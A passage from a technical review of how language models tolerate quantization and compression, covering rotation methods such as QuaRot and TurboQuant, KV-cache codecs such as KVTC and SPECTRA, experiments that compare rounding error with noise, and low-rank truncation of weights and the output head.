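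With QuaRot holding weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, Llama-2-70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tests. At 6 and 8 bits, Ashkboos and colleagues report no loss for Llama 2 models, even with nearest rounding and no sample text. Earlier methods for 4-bit activations kept outlier channels at higher precision, but QuaRot does not need to. Before rounding, the versions of the model with and without outlier channels compute the same function, so the outliers made rounding harder but held no information that depended on those particular coordinates.

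### TurboQuant and its guarantee

*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) applies random rotation to the KV cache and proves a limit on the resulting error. The method stores the length of each key or value vector, divides the vector by that length, and multiplies the unit vector by a random rotation matrix.

The rotated vector is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever the original vector was, so the distribution of each coordinate is known in advance. In d dimensions, its density is proportional to (1 − x²)^((d−3)/2), which is very close to a normal distribution with variance 1/d. For a head with 128 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.088.

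Because the distribution is known, the method can use one fixed grid for every vector, with no sample text and no scale for each block. The grid points minimize the average squared error, so they are closer together near zero, where most values lie. At 2 bits they are ±0.453/√d and ±1.51/√d, or ±0.040 and ±0.133 for 128 dimensions. The method stores the index of the nearest point for each coordinate. To recover the vector, it looks up the points and reverses the rotation.

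For a vector of length one, the average squared error is at most

(√3π/2) × 4^(−b), or about 2.72 × 4^(−b)

The guaranteed error is within a factor of 2.72 of Shannon's limit of 4^(−b), which no method can beat for every vector. The factor comes from applying a classical formula for the error of the best fine grid to a normal distribution. At low precision, the method's error is below the guaranteed bound.

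| Bits | Average relative squared error | Guaranteed maximum | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 68% | 25% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 17% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The guarantee applies to any vector, including pure noise, so it does not depend on how language models store information. It also limits only the error in the stored vectors. The earlier examples with queries and keys showed that the change in the model's behaviour has to be measured separately.

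### The one-bit correction

A grid that minimizes squared error tends to shrink vectors slightly, but at 1 bit the dot product between a query and a rounded key is on average only 2/π, or 64%, of its true value. Softmax cancels an amount added to every score, but not a factor that multiplies every score. In the earlier two-token example, scores of 2 and 0 would become 1.27 and 0, changing the attention weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.78 and 0.22.

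One version of TurboQuant removes this bias. It spends b − 1 bits per coordinate on the grid and the last bit on the leftover error r. It multiplies r by a random matrix S, stores only the signs of the result, and also stores the length of r. When it recovers the vector, it adds

(√(π/2) / d) × ‖r‖ × Sᵀ sign(Sr)

The estimated dot product is then correct on average. But each estimate gains a random error, with variance up to (π/2d) × ‖r‖² × ‖q‖² for a query q, and the first stage has one bit fewer. In Zandieh and colleagues' tests on text embeddings, the corrected version estimated dot products more accurately at low precision and less accurately at higher precision.

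### Cache results and later disputes

On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.06 both with its original cache and with TurboQuant at 3.5 bits. With TurboQuant at 2.5 bits it averaged 49.44, compared with 48.50 for KIVI at 3 bits. With the cache reduced to a quarter of its size, the model also matched its original performance at finding a planted sentence in texts of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens.

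The 2.5-bit setting uses 3 bits for each of 32 outlier channels and 2 bits for each of the other 96. Zandieh and colleagues split the channels into these two groups before rotating each one, so this setting still depends on which original coordinates are large.

Independent results are less favourable. *RateQuant* (2026) measured Qwen3-8B's average perplexity with TurboQuant caches at 9.95 with 4 bits, 10.01 with 3.5, 10.92 with 3 and 11.82 with 2.5. It also reports how much of the loss a better division of bits recovers, which implies a perplexity of about 9.53 without rounding. If so, 3.5 bits would raise perplexity by about 5%. Perplexity may detect damage that LongBench misses, and the model is also different.

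*AnchorKV* (2026) describes a setup that leaves the first two and last two layers unrounded to match TurboQuant's reported results. Leaving these layers unrounded reduces the compression.

The one-bit correction has done particularly badly. *HyperQuant* (2026) reproduces a comparison on a Qwen2.5-7B model at three increasingly coarse settings, where perplexity rose by 3.1%, 8.6% and 63% without the correction and by 8.0%, 50.4% and 772% with it. *OScaR* (2026) also found that the correction made results worse and left it out of its comparison, which used a community implementation because there was no official one. This is probably because the correction adds random errors to the scores, which softmax turns into large changes in attention, while the bias it removes only evens out the attention weights somewhat.

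How much of the method is new is also disputed. According to *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026), the basic version is a special case of EDEN, an older method that also multiplies the rounded vector by an adjustable scale. Choosing the scale correctly removes the bias without using a bit to correct it. In the note's experiments, EDEN at 2 bits was more accurate than corrected TurboQuant at 3 bits.

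*Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* examines TurboQuant's overlap with RaBitQ, an earlier method for searching large collections of vectors that also rotates them at random before rounding. It also reports problems in reproducing TurboQuant's results. Zandieh and colleagues report that the same job took 0.0021 seconds with TurboQuant and 3,957 seconds with RaBitQ, but the comparison is plainly uneven because TurboQuant ran on a GPU and RaBitQ on a CPU.

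None of these disputes puts the value of rotation itself in doubt. EDEN and RaBitQ rotate their vectors too.

### Comparing rounding with noise of the same size

Rotation makes the rounding error smaller, and it might also make an error of a given size less harmful. According to the second-order formula, only the size of the error in each coordinate should matter if errors in different coordinates are unrelated. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) tested this by replacing the rounding error with random noise of equal size.

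The experiments rounded the residual stream at one block in models from four families, Pythia, GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. The tasks used random tokens so that the models could not rely on language patterns learned in training. In the induction task, the model must copy the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In the retrieval task, it must output the value paired with a given key.

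One control replaced the error with Gaussian noise of the same average power in each coordinate. Another kept the exact size of every error but randomized its sign. The table gives the median share of original accuracy that remained, across model families and three depths.

| Change to the residual stream | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 0.681 | 0.272 |
| 3-bit rounding | 0.001 | 0.000 |
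| Gaussian noise, same size as the 3-bit error | 0.681 | 0.219 |
| 3-bit error with random signs | 0.695 | 0.188 |
| 3-bit rounding in a rotated basis | 0.980 | 0.694 |

Rounding to 3 bits destroyed induction, while random noise of the same size left about two-thirds of it intact. The simple form of the second-order argument is based only on the size of the errors, so it cannot explain this difference. Rotation then raised the intact share to nearly all, presumably mostly because the error was smaller. The retrieval figures are less reliable, because the models answered only 27% to 46% of those questions correctly before rounding.

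Randomizing the signs of the errors removed most of the damage, so the damage must come from the pattern of those signs. As Sathyanarayanan and Xu randomized more of the signs, accuracy recovered smoothly until it matched accuracy with Gaussian noise.

The deadzone shows why the signs of rounding errors matter. Rounding turns (0.3, −0.8, 1.1, 0.2, 20) into (0, 0, 0, 0, 20), so the error in each small value is exactly the opposite of the value. If a later layer detects this pattern by taking the dot product with (0.3, −0.8, 1.1, 0.2, 0), the original vector gives 1.98 and the rounded one gives 0. If the errors had the same sizes but random signs, each small value would either disappear or double, and the dot product would still be 1.98 on average. With only four values, a single result could be far from that average, but with 4,096 normally distributed values, it would typically be within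 about 3% of the correct one.

The same amount of error can therefore erase a pattern or barely disturb it. This is good evidence for the third explanation, because the models could still use information spread over many coordinates when every coordinate had a sizeable random error, but not when the errors all opposed the signal.

Larger models can show the same pattern at a lower precision. Qwen2.5-32B kept 98% of its induction accuracy at 3 bits but only 9% at 2 bits. It kept 87% under noise of the same size as the 2-bit quantization error.

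### Crest factors and the deadzone in whole models

In a second set of experiments, Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the input to every matrix in every layer, as a deployed W4A4 model would. They used the crest factor to measure how far outliers stretched the grid. The table covers the input to the last matrix of the feed-forward block, which had the worst outliers.

| Model | Crest factor before rotation | Crest factor after | 4-bit error before | 4-bit error after |
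|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.2 | 3.9 | 37.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.3 | 3.7 | 24.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 | 3.9 | 34.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, rotated in blocks | 33.1 | 7.0 | 33.9% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, rotated at full width | 33.1 | 3.9 | 33.9% | 2.5% |

The earlier formula for error power, c²/(12 × 7²) at 4 bits, gives 2.6% for a crest factor of 3.9 and 8.3% for 7.0, very close to the measured errors. For a crest factor of 27 it gives 124%, which is far too high, because rounding a value to zero loses only the value itself.

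Before rotation, 93% to 98% of these inputs' values rounded to zero, and those values held 19% to 31% of the energy. After a full rotation, 19% to 22% of the values rounded to zero, and they held only 0.5% of the energy.

The unrotated models had collapsed at 4 bits, with a perplexity of 142 for Llama-3.2-3B and 35,162 for Qwen3-1.7B, so comparisons between kinds of error are more informative at 6 bits. At 6 bits, Gaussian noise of equal power did 54% as much damage as real rounding to Llama's induction accuracy and 47% as much to Qwen's. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu applied only the deadzone part of the rounding error, it did 54% as much damage as the full error to Llama's retrieval and 125% as much to Qwen's. The figure can exceed 100% because the rest of the error can offset some of the deadzone's effect.

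After rotation at 4 bits, Gaussian noise did 81% to 121% as much damage to induction as the real error in the five models tested. The deadzone alone now did only 8% to 28% as much. The size of the error mattered most in this setting, as the second-order formula predicts.

A test of stochastic rounding supports this. Stochastic rounding moves a number up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. This removes the bias of nearest rounding but roughly doubles the error power. It made results worse in every rotated model tested, and Llama's perplexity rose from 8.42 to 10.11. TurboQuant's one-bit correction may have failed for a similar reason, since it also removes a bias by adding random error.

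### Where the rotated error still differs from noise

On the retrieval task, noise caused only 59% as much damage as real rounding in Llama-3.2-3B and 63% as much in Gemma-2-2B, even after a full rotation. The rounding error in those models must still contain some harmful structure.

For facts stored in the weights, the difference went the other way, with Gaussian noise doing more damage than rounding. Llama-3.2-3B answered 777 of 2,000 general-knowledge questions correctly before rounding. It lost 227 of those answers after rotated 4-bit rounding, 242 when the same errors had random signs, and 506 with Gaussian noise of equal power, even though perplexity was almost the same with noise (8.94) as with rounding (8.84). The gap was much smaller in Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 247 answers with noise and 211 with rounding.

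The random-sign control reproduces the way the error spreads over coordinates, and the Gaussian noise does not. Sathyanarayanan and Xu therefore conclude that this spread protects stored facts. So even after rotation, an error's effect depends on more than its total size.

The crest factor is also only a rough guide to a model's test scores. Without rotation, rounding deleted 31% of the energy in Llama-3.2-3B and 19% in Qwen3-1.7B. Yet of the two, only Qwen clearly lost more general-knowledge answers than a rotated version with similar perplexity.

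### When rotation helps little or does harm

QuaRot has Hadamard matrices for only some widths. It has none for 9,728, the input width of the last feed-forward matrix in Qwen3-4B, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu first rotated that input in 19 separate blocks of 512. An outlier's energy then stays inside its block. Rounding only this kind of input raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.3.

A suitable matrix of width 9,728 can be built from Hadamard matrices of widths 76 and 128. With all inputs rounded, it reduced the loss on TriviaQA from 11.2 percentage points to 6.0. In Qwen2.5-7B, which had a milder version of the problem, the loss fell from 3.8 points to 1.8. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose block-rotated inputs already had few outliers, the full rotation made no measurable difference. Ten of the 42 popular models surveyed have at least one width that QuaRot cannot rotate in one piece.

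Some methods train the rotation instead of choosing it at random. Sathyanarayanan and Xu trained one to reduce the loss on ordinary text. The trained rotation lowered Qwen3-4B's perplexity from 10.29 to 9.73 and raised its TriviaQA accuracy by 2.6 points, but it also lowered retrieval accuracy by 6.2 points.

In principle, rotation can also work poorly with some number formats. NVFP4 uses a separate scale for each block of 16 numbers, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own block. Rotating a whole 128-dimensional head helps that block but spreads the outlier's energy to the other seven, which can make their quantization steps larger. *FlagRot* (2026) proposes selective rotation for low-bit KV caches.

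### Whether the original coordinates matter

Outliers keep appearing in the same few coordinates of the residual stream, so its axes must not be completely arbitrary. Something in the design or training of these models must treat coordinates differently from other directions.

RMSNorm's learned weights depend on the original axes, because there is one weight for each coordinate. Qiu and colleagues found that these weights are very small for the outlier coordinates, so trained models do use the original axes. A developer can move the weights elsewhere in the network afterwards, but the model was trained with them in place.

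Coordinates also matter inside the feed-forward block. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) with the 2×2 Hadamard matrix, we get (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating before the nonlinear function would therefore change the model, so QuaRot has to apply its rotation here after that function.

The training method is another possible source. Most developers train language models with Adam or a close variant. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, and if we rotate the weights, its path rotates with them. Adam divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient, so its first step has the same length in every coordinate. For a gradient of (3, 1), which points at 18 degrees, Adam's first step is along (1, 1), at 45 degrees. If we rotated the axes so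 that the gradient lay along the first one, Adam would move straight along the gradient.

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Devender Singh (2026) tested this in attention heads. A head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product. Applying the same rotation to both matrices in the head's internal space leaves the product, and so the model's output, unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started out identical except for such a rotation.

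The two copies stayed together under gradient descent and under a version of Adam with one shared step size for all coordinates. With ordinary Adam, they separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as two copies that differed only by a tiny random disturbance. At the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

This shows that Adam's results depend on the choice of axes, but not that Adam creates outliers, because the experiment was on the internal space of attention heads and did not measure outliers. Qiu's experiments give good reasons for outliers to exist under any optimizer, but if Adam favors certain axes, that would help explain why outliers line up with single coordinates. Devender Singh also cites 2025 work that found Adam trains transformers less well after their weights are randomly rotated, so axes that make no difference to a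 finished model may still be useful during training.

Given this symmetry, separately trained models might learn nearly the same thing and differ mainly by a rotation. Computational invariance makes this possible, because two models can compute the same function with their residual streams rotated relative to each other, but it doesn't show that training produces such models. In Singh's experiment, the copies started as rotations of each other, and training with Adam made the product of the two matrices differ between them. A rotation inside the head cannot change that product, so models trained separately with Adam can differ by more than a rotation of this kind.

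### Superposition as a reason for tolerance

A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly so. According to the superposition hypothesis, models give each feature, such as a topic or a grammatical role, its own direction, even when there are more features than dimensions. This works as long as only a few features are active at once. Elhage and others showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks trained on artificial data can learn to do this.

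Superposition would explain tolerance of noise, because a model that uses it must already work despite interference between features. Suppose 100 features are active in a 4,096-dimensional vector, each with strength 1 and a random direction. Two random directions have a dot product of about 1/64, positive or negative. When a layer reads one feature by taking the dot product with its direction, the other 99 add a disturbance of about √99/64, or 0.155.

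The vector's length is about 10. Rotated 4-bit rounding with a relative squared error of 2.5% adds an error of length 1.6 in a more or less random direction. About 1/64 of that, or 0.025, affects the reading of any one feature. The squares of independent disturbances add, so rounding raises the total disturbance only from 0.155 to 0.157. It should therefore have little effect on a model that already works despite the interference.

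This calculation is an inference that assumes the directions are random. Training may instead arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere much less, and rounding would then account for a larger share of the disturbance.

The noise experiments support the idea that information is spread over many coordinates, and superposition is one of several ways to store it like this. Even a vector holding just one feature, spread over many coordinates, would tolerate random errors better than a deadzone that deletes the whole pattern. Sathyanarayanan and Xu decomposed activations into separate features using sparse dictionaries, a method inspired by the superposition hypothesis. Unrotated rounding weakened the features, as expected from a deadzone, while noise of the same size strengthened them. Sathyanarayanan and Xu did not test whether models with more superposition tolerate more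 noise.

A related threshold account explained almost none of the individual retrieval failures when tested. Under this account, each reading has a margin for error, and retrieval should fail when the noise in an attention score exceeds the gap between the correct token and its closest rival.

They also restored selected attention heads in rounded models to full precision. In Qwen3-4B, restoring 30 of its 1,152 heads undid 71% of the retrieval damage, measured by the probability given to the correct answer. Yet none of the 12 most important heads mattered on its own, and only one did in Llama-3.2-3B and two in Qwen3-1.7B. The retrieval damage came from small errors in many heads, so the margin of any single reading is a poor predictor of whether the model will find the answer.

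## Fourth explanation: a few directions carry most of the signal

QuaRot and TurboQuant rotate vectors so that no coordinate is much larger than the rest. Other methods instead rotate them to gather most of their energy into a few coordinates, then store those precisely and round the others coarsely or drop them. This works only if the vectors extend much further along some directions than others, as cached keys and values do.

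The fourth explanation is that models tolerate compression because a few directions carry nearly everything that matters. There is good evidence that a few directions hold most of the energy in the KV cache, but directions with little energy can still matter. In the matrix that produces a model's token scores, for example, removing the weakest directions does more harm than removing directions at random.

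### How many directions keys need

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It subtracts the average vector and finds the direction with the largest variance. It then repeatedly finds the direction with the largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The vectors' coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated.

*Loki* (Singhania, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applied PCA to the keys of each attention head in 11 models, using three collections of English text. In models with 128 dimensions per head, about 80 directions held 90% of the variance on average. The number for a given layer was nearly the same on all three collections, so it depends mostly on the model. Early layers usually needed fewer directions than later ones.

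Keys also needed fewer directions before the model added position information to them. Most current models add it with rotary embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in each key by angles that depend on the token's position. Identical keys at different positions then point in different directions, so the keys as a whole spread over more directions.

Loki uses the leading directions only to choose tokens. It computes rough attention scores from the top quarter or half of the directions, selects between an eighth and a quarter of the tokens by highest score, and computes exact scores for those tokens using all the directions. This saves time but no memory. At a setting that made attention up to 45% faster in Llama-2-13B, accuracy fell by an average of 6.8% over eight models and six tests. The leading directions are enough to find roughly which tokens matter.

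### Comparing real keys with random ones

If keys varied equally in every direction, holding 90% of their variance would take 90% of the directions, or 115 of 128. Loki reports 80, so the keys are only moderately low-rank.

Small samples can also make random vectors look low-rank. Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, checked for this by comparing real keys with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. In 64-dimensional heads, the top eight directions should hold 12.5% of the variance of random keys, but in samples of 128 tokens they held 29.4%, because PCA picks the directions that happen to vary most in the sample.

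The variance in real keys was far more concentrated than this. In the six GPT-2 and Pythia models with 64 dimensions per head, the top eight directions held 73% to 89% of the variance, so sample size cannot explain the result.

A second check is harder to interpret. Balasubramanian shuffled the token positions within each text, and the shuffled keys of the smallest Pythia model reached 82%, close to the real keys' 89%. But reordering a set of vectors does not change how much of their variance lies along each direction, so the shuffling must have altered the keys in some other way. It is unclear what the 7-point gap measures.

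### When to concentrate energy and when to spread it

Suppose a key has two independent channels with standard deviations of 8 and 1, and we have 8 bits to store it. If each grid extends to three standard deviations, a 4-bit grid for the larger channel has a step of 24/7, or about 3.4.

If both channels share this step, the larger one has an average squared error of s²/12, or 0.98. About 91% of the smaller channel's values round to zero, and its error is 0.76, three-quarters of its variance. Rotating the key by 45 degrees gives two channels with a standard deviation of 5.7 each. The shared step falls to 2.4, and the total error falls from 1.74 to 0.99.

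We can do better without the rotation by giving each channel its own scale and moving one bit from the small channel to the large one.

| Standard deviations | Scale | Bits | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 1 | Shared | 4 and 4 | 1.74 |
| 5.7 and 5.7 (rotated) | Shared | 4 and 4 | 0.99 |
| 8 and 1 | Separate | 4 and 4 | 0.99 |
| 8 and 1 | Separate | 5 and 3 | 0.30 |
| 5.7 and 5.7 (rotated) | Separate | 5 and 3 | 2.82 |

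Spreading the energy across channels helps when they must share a scale and use the same number of bits, as with QuaRot. If each channel has its own scale, spreading gains nothing. If the number of bits can also vary by channel, spreading is harmful, because it removes the differences in energy that made it worthwhile to give some channels more bits than others.

A classical rule from signal coding, called reverse water-filling, gives the best split. If channel j has variance v_j, it should receive

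b_j = average bits + ½ log₂(v_j / geometric mean of the variances)

Each doubling of a channel's variance therefore adds half a bit to its allocation. In the example, the variances are 64 and 1 and their geometric mean is 8, so the ideal split is 5.5 and 2.5 bits. With only 2 bits in total, the rule gives 2.5 and −0.5. A channel cannot have fewer than zero bits, so the program drops the second channel and gives both bits to the first. Low-rank truncation is thus the extreme case of giving some directions fewer bits than others.

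### Codecs that give each direction its own precision

*KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (Staniszewski and Łańcucki, 2025) introduces KVTC, which compresses a KV cache in much the same way as JPEG compresses an image. KVTC undoes the rotary embeddings on a token's keys, then joins the keys from many heads and layers into one long vector and the values into another. It rotates each vector into principal directions computed once from sample text. A search algorithm sets the number of bits for each group of directions, and many of the weakest get none. Lossless compression then shrinks the result further.

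Joining the heads lets KVTC exploit similarities between them. Staniszewski and Łańcucki compared the keys that different heads produced for the same token, and the cosine similarity was usually below 0.2. After they rotated one head's keys to match the other's as closely as possible, the similarity rose substantially. The similarity between values rose less. If one head's keys were an exact rotation of another's, storing both would take no more directions than storing one.

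On two short tests, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy hardly changed at any level of compression.

| Cache | Compression | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 5 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| KVTC | 9 to 10 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| KVTC | 18 to 22 | 56.9 | 60.1 |
| KVTC | 34 to 44 | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| KVTC | 60 to 88 | 57.2 | 60.7 |

Scores that stay level up to 88-fold compression are probably better evidence about the tests than about the cache. KVTC leaves the first 4 tokens and roughly the last 128 uncompressed, so the model may read much of the current question at full precision. When Staniszewski and Łańcucki also compressed either of these groups, at a 64-fold setting, accuracy sometimes collapsed. They claim only about 20-fold compression for reasoning and long texts in general, and 40-fold or more for particular uses.

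*SPECTRA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used longer tests. In the keys it examined, the top quarter of the principal directions held 96% of the energy. This is not directly comparable with Loki's result, which looks far less concentrated. Loki measured variance, which leaves out the average key, while energy usually includes it.

In the earlier example of four keys, (19, 0.3), (20, −0.8), (21, 1.1) and (20, 0.2), the first channel holds 99.9% of the energy but only 52% of the variance. Nearly all of that channel's energy comes from its average value of 20, whose effect softmax cancels. A large average key may also account for part of the 96%.

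SPECTRA stores a shorter vector in place of each key and value, and divides bits unevenly among the vector's coordinates using the water-filling rule. At an average of one bit per channel, this made the error in the attention output up to 5.5 times smaller than dividing the bits equally. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on eight long-text tasks from LongBench.

| Cache | Compression | Average of eight tasks | Code completion (LCC) |
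|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 53.2 | 65.7 |
| SPECTRA | 3.6 | 53.6 | 65.7 |
| KIVI | 7.1 | 51.2 | 61.9 |
| SPECTRA | 7.7 | 54.0 | 65.4 |
| TurboQuant | 8.0 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SPECTRA | 8.8 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| SPECTRA | 11.1 | 48.8 | 52.8 |

Compression of about 4 times barely lowers the average score. At 7.7 times, the average is higher than the original model's, but only because the score on one code-completion test, RepoBench-P, rose from 57.1 to 63.4. Without that test, both averages are 52.7. Each task had only 150 questions, and Zhang and colleagues report the best configuration they found at each level of compression, which favours lucky results.

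The paper describes the method as usable at up to 12-fold compression. At that level, the model still finds a single planted fact every time, but this is an easy test. Compression of 11.1 times seriously damages performance on code, with losses of 13 points on LCC and 9 on RepoBench-P. The model also lost 6 points on questions about scientific papers and at most 2.2 on each of the other five tasks. The average drop was similar for Mistral-7B, from 53.2 to 48.9.

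Zhang and colleagues also tested different ways of reaching the same compression. Keeping fewer directions at 3 or 4 bits scored better than keeping more at 2 bits. For the cache, this strongly supports the fourth explanation, because deleting whole directions did less harm than rounding all of them very coarsely.

### Removing small directions from the weights

A weight matrix has singular directions whether or not the model's inputs ever use them. Removing the smallest ones sometimes even improves a model's answers. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) describes a method called LASER, which keeps only the largest singular directions of one matrix in one layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

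LASER raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 13.1% to 24.0% on CounterFact, a set of factual questions. The gains came mostly from facts that appeared rarely in the training data. Cutting directions from the feed-forward matrices of later layers helped most, while cutting them from early layers did harm. Attention matrices could also lose many directions without much damage, but the benefit was smaller.

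Sharma and colleagues tested what the small directions do by running the model with only those directions in the matrix. On questions that the model had answered correctly only after LASER, it now gave either a very common word such as "the" or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. The researchers suggest that the large and small directions lead to different answers, and that the model outputs a common word when the two conflict.

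This does not mean that small directions are noise in general. For each model and task, Sharma and colleagues searched for the best matrix to cut and the number of directions to keep. They measured accuracy on data they had not used in the search, so the gains are real for those tasks, but the same cut may not help with another model or task. Llama-2-7B gained only 2 points on CounterFact, and GPT-J gained nothing on HotpotQA, a test with longer answers. Cutting the first matrix of a feed-forward block raised GPT-J's perplexity on its own training data from 4.8 to 5.0.

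LASER sometimes improved accuracy but made loss worse. It raised GPT-J's accuracy at predicting a person's gender from a short biography from 70.9% to 97.5%, but loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20. The model chose the correct answer more often, but the average log-probability it assigned to that answer fell.

In 2025, Staats and colleagues reported that removing the smallest tenth of the singular directions from some matrices can do more harm than removing larger ones, depending on the type of matrix and whether the model has been fine-tuned. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Weilun Xu, 2026) summarizes their results and a similar 2022 finding about BERT, an older language model.

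### Why keeping 95% of the energy can fail

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, found a much larger failure. They multiplied each head's query matrix by its key matrix to get a single matrix that determines how strongly any two tokens attend to each other. In two small models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, this matrix could have up to 64 singular directions, but about 20 held 90% of its energy and 32 held more than 95%.

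Cutting the key and value projections to 32 directions nevertheless left only 15% of the output tokens matching the original, compared with 100% without truncation. Qasim and colleagues conclude that low-rank structure explains how attention works but cannot be used for lossy compression without degrading the model's output.

SPECTRA and KVTC also drop directions, yet models that use them still score well. This is most likely because Qasim and colleagues measured energy in the weights, whereas these two codecs measure it in the keys and values that the model produces.

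The earlier matrix with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6) has singular values of 10 and 2. Suppose a typical input has a length of 1 along the first singular direction and 10 along the second. The outputs have lengths of 10 and 20, so the second piece produces 400 of the 500 units of output energy. Truncating the matrix to its first piece keeps 96% of the matrix's energy but only 20% of the output's.

SPECTRA avoids this mistake by choosing its approximation Ŵ of a key or value matrix W to minimize

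average of ‖hW − hŴ‖² over real inputs h

Errors then count heavily along directions that inputs often use and not at all along directions they never use. Zhang and colleagues compared this with truncation based on the weights alone. At half the rank, the point where Qasim's models failed, weighting by the inputs made the error in the reconstructed keys and values about 13 times smaller.

The 95% figure also covers only the product of the query and key matrices, without rotary embeddings, although the truncation changed the value matrices too. Zhang and colleagues found that energy is spread over more directions in values than in keys, so SPECTRA keeps more directions for values. Cutting both to 32 directions may have damaged the values more than the keys.

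The two kinds of method also divide the space differently. Qasim and colleagues applied the same limit to every head, although some heads had an effective rank near one and others nearly filled their space. KVTC pools the heads and gives more bits to the directions with more energy. It also leaves the first and last tokens uncompressed.

Some of the gap comes from the tests. Token match is a strict measure, because one early difference can change everything the model writes after it. Cache eviction scored almost as badly, with five methods matching only 6% to 28% of the original output even when they kept three-quarters of the tokens. Models with SPECTRA or KVTC may word their output differently from the original and still solve the task. Those models were also much larger, mostly with 7 billion parameters or more.

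These differences are enough to reject the general claim that low-rank structure cannot be used for compression. We do not know which difference caused the failure, because nobody has applied both kinds of truncation to the same model and scored them on the same test.

### Weak directions that decide the next word

Weilun Xu tested the link between size and importance more directly, in experiments on the output head (the unembedding), which produces the token scores (logits). Only softmax comes after it, so no later layer can correct for a change.

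In each of ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, Xu sorted the output head's singular directions by singular value and divided them into twenty equal bands. Xu then took the final vector for a text and replaced its component in one band with the average over other texts, which erased whatever was particular to that text along those directions. As a control, Xu made changes of the same length along random directions.

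Replacing the weakest band moved the logits less than the random changes did, as expected from its small singular values. But it raised the KL divergence and the loss several times more than the random changes did. The model's most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes.

The distance that the logits move counts every token equally, while a prediction depends almost entirely on a few plausible tokens. Suppose a model gives two candidates a probability of 0.5 each and all other tokens almost none. Now take two directions:

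- Moving one unit along direction A shifts the logits of 10,000 implausible tokens by 1, half of them up and half down, and leaves the two candidates alone. Its singular value is √10,000, or 100.
- Moving one unit along direction B raises one candidate's logit by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. Its singular value is √2, or about 1.4.

Direction A has almost no effect on the prediction, while direction B changes the two probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.88 and 0.12. A singular value measures how much the whole vocabulary varies along a direction, so a direction that separates only a few words has a small singular value.

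Real output heads show this pattern. The weakest 5% of directions held several times their proportional share of the difference between the model's two leading candidates. Most of this excess also appears between common tokens in general. When Xu picked pairs of tokens according to how often the model predicts them, ignoring the context, the pairs differed much more along the weakest directions than pairs drawn evenly from the vocabulary. The two leading candidates exceeded these frequency-matched pairs by a further 29% to 59%.

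The damage is also uneven across texts. In the typical text, replacing the weakest band raised the loss no more than a random change did. Most of the total excess over a random change came from the tenth of texts where that excess was largest. This may explain why Joshi and colleagues, whose 2025 results Xu cites, could remove the smallest 5% to 15% of the singular values with little change in task accuracy.

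### Ranking directions by their consequences

If size is a poor guide, a developer can rank directions by their expected effect on the prediction. For each singular direction i, Xu calculated

average over sample texts of ½ × a_i² × Var_p(ℓ_i)

Here a_i is how far the final vector lies from its average along direction i, and ℓ_i is the list of logit changes produced by moving the vector one unit in that direction. Var_p is the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by the probability p that the model gives it. In the two-candidate example with a_i = 1, the formula gives nearly 0 for direction A and 0.5 for direction B.

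The formula is a second-order approximation, like the one for rounding errors in weights. It estimates the KL divergence caused by replacing a component with its average, so the directions with the lowest estimates should be the safest to remove. Xu calls this consequence-ranked truncation.

Xu removed 20% of the output head's directions in several ways, without retraining. Removing those with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing directions at random. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, so perplexity was 1.1 to 3.5 times as high as with random removal. Consequence-ranked truncation raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal. At most 27% of the directions it removed were also among those with the smallest singular values.

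A third method, adapted from the compression technique SVD-LLM, minimizes the average error in the logits over real texts, much as SPECTRA minimizes the error in keys and values. Although it does not consider which tokens are plausible, it raised the loss less than consequence-ranked truncation in nine of the ten models at 20% of the rank.

This method's success shows that measuring distance can work if the measurement includes how far the model's vectors extend along each direction. Singular values leave this out, because they measure only how much the output head amplifies each direction. In the layers just before the output, the weakest band held between 1.5 and 6.6 times its share of the variance, so the model's vectors vary a lot along directions that the output head amplifies little.

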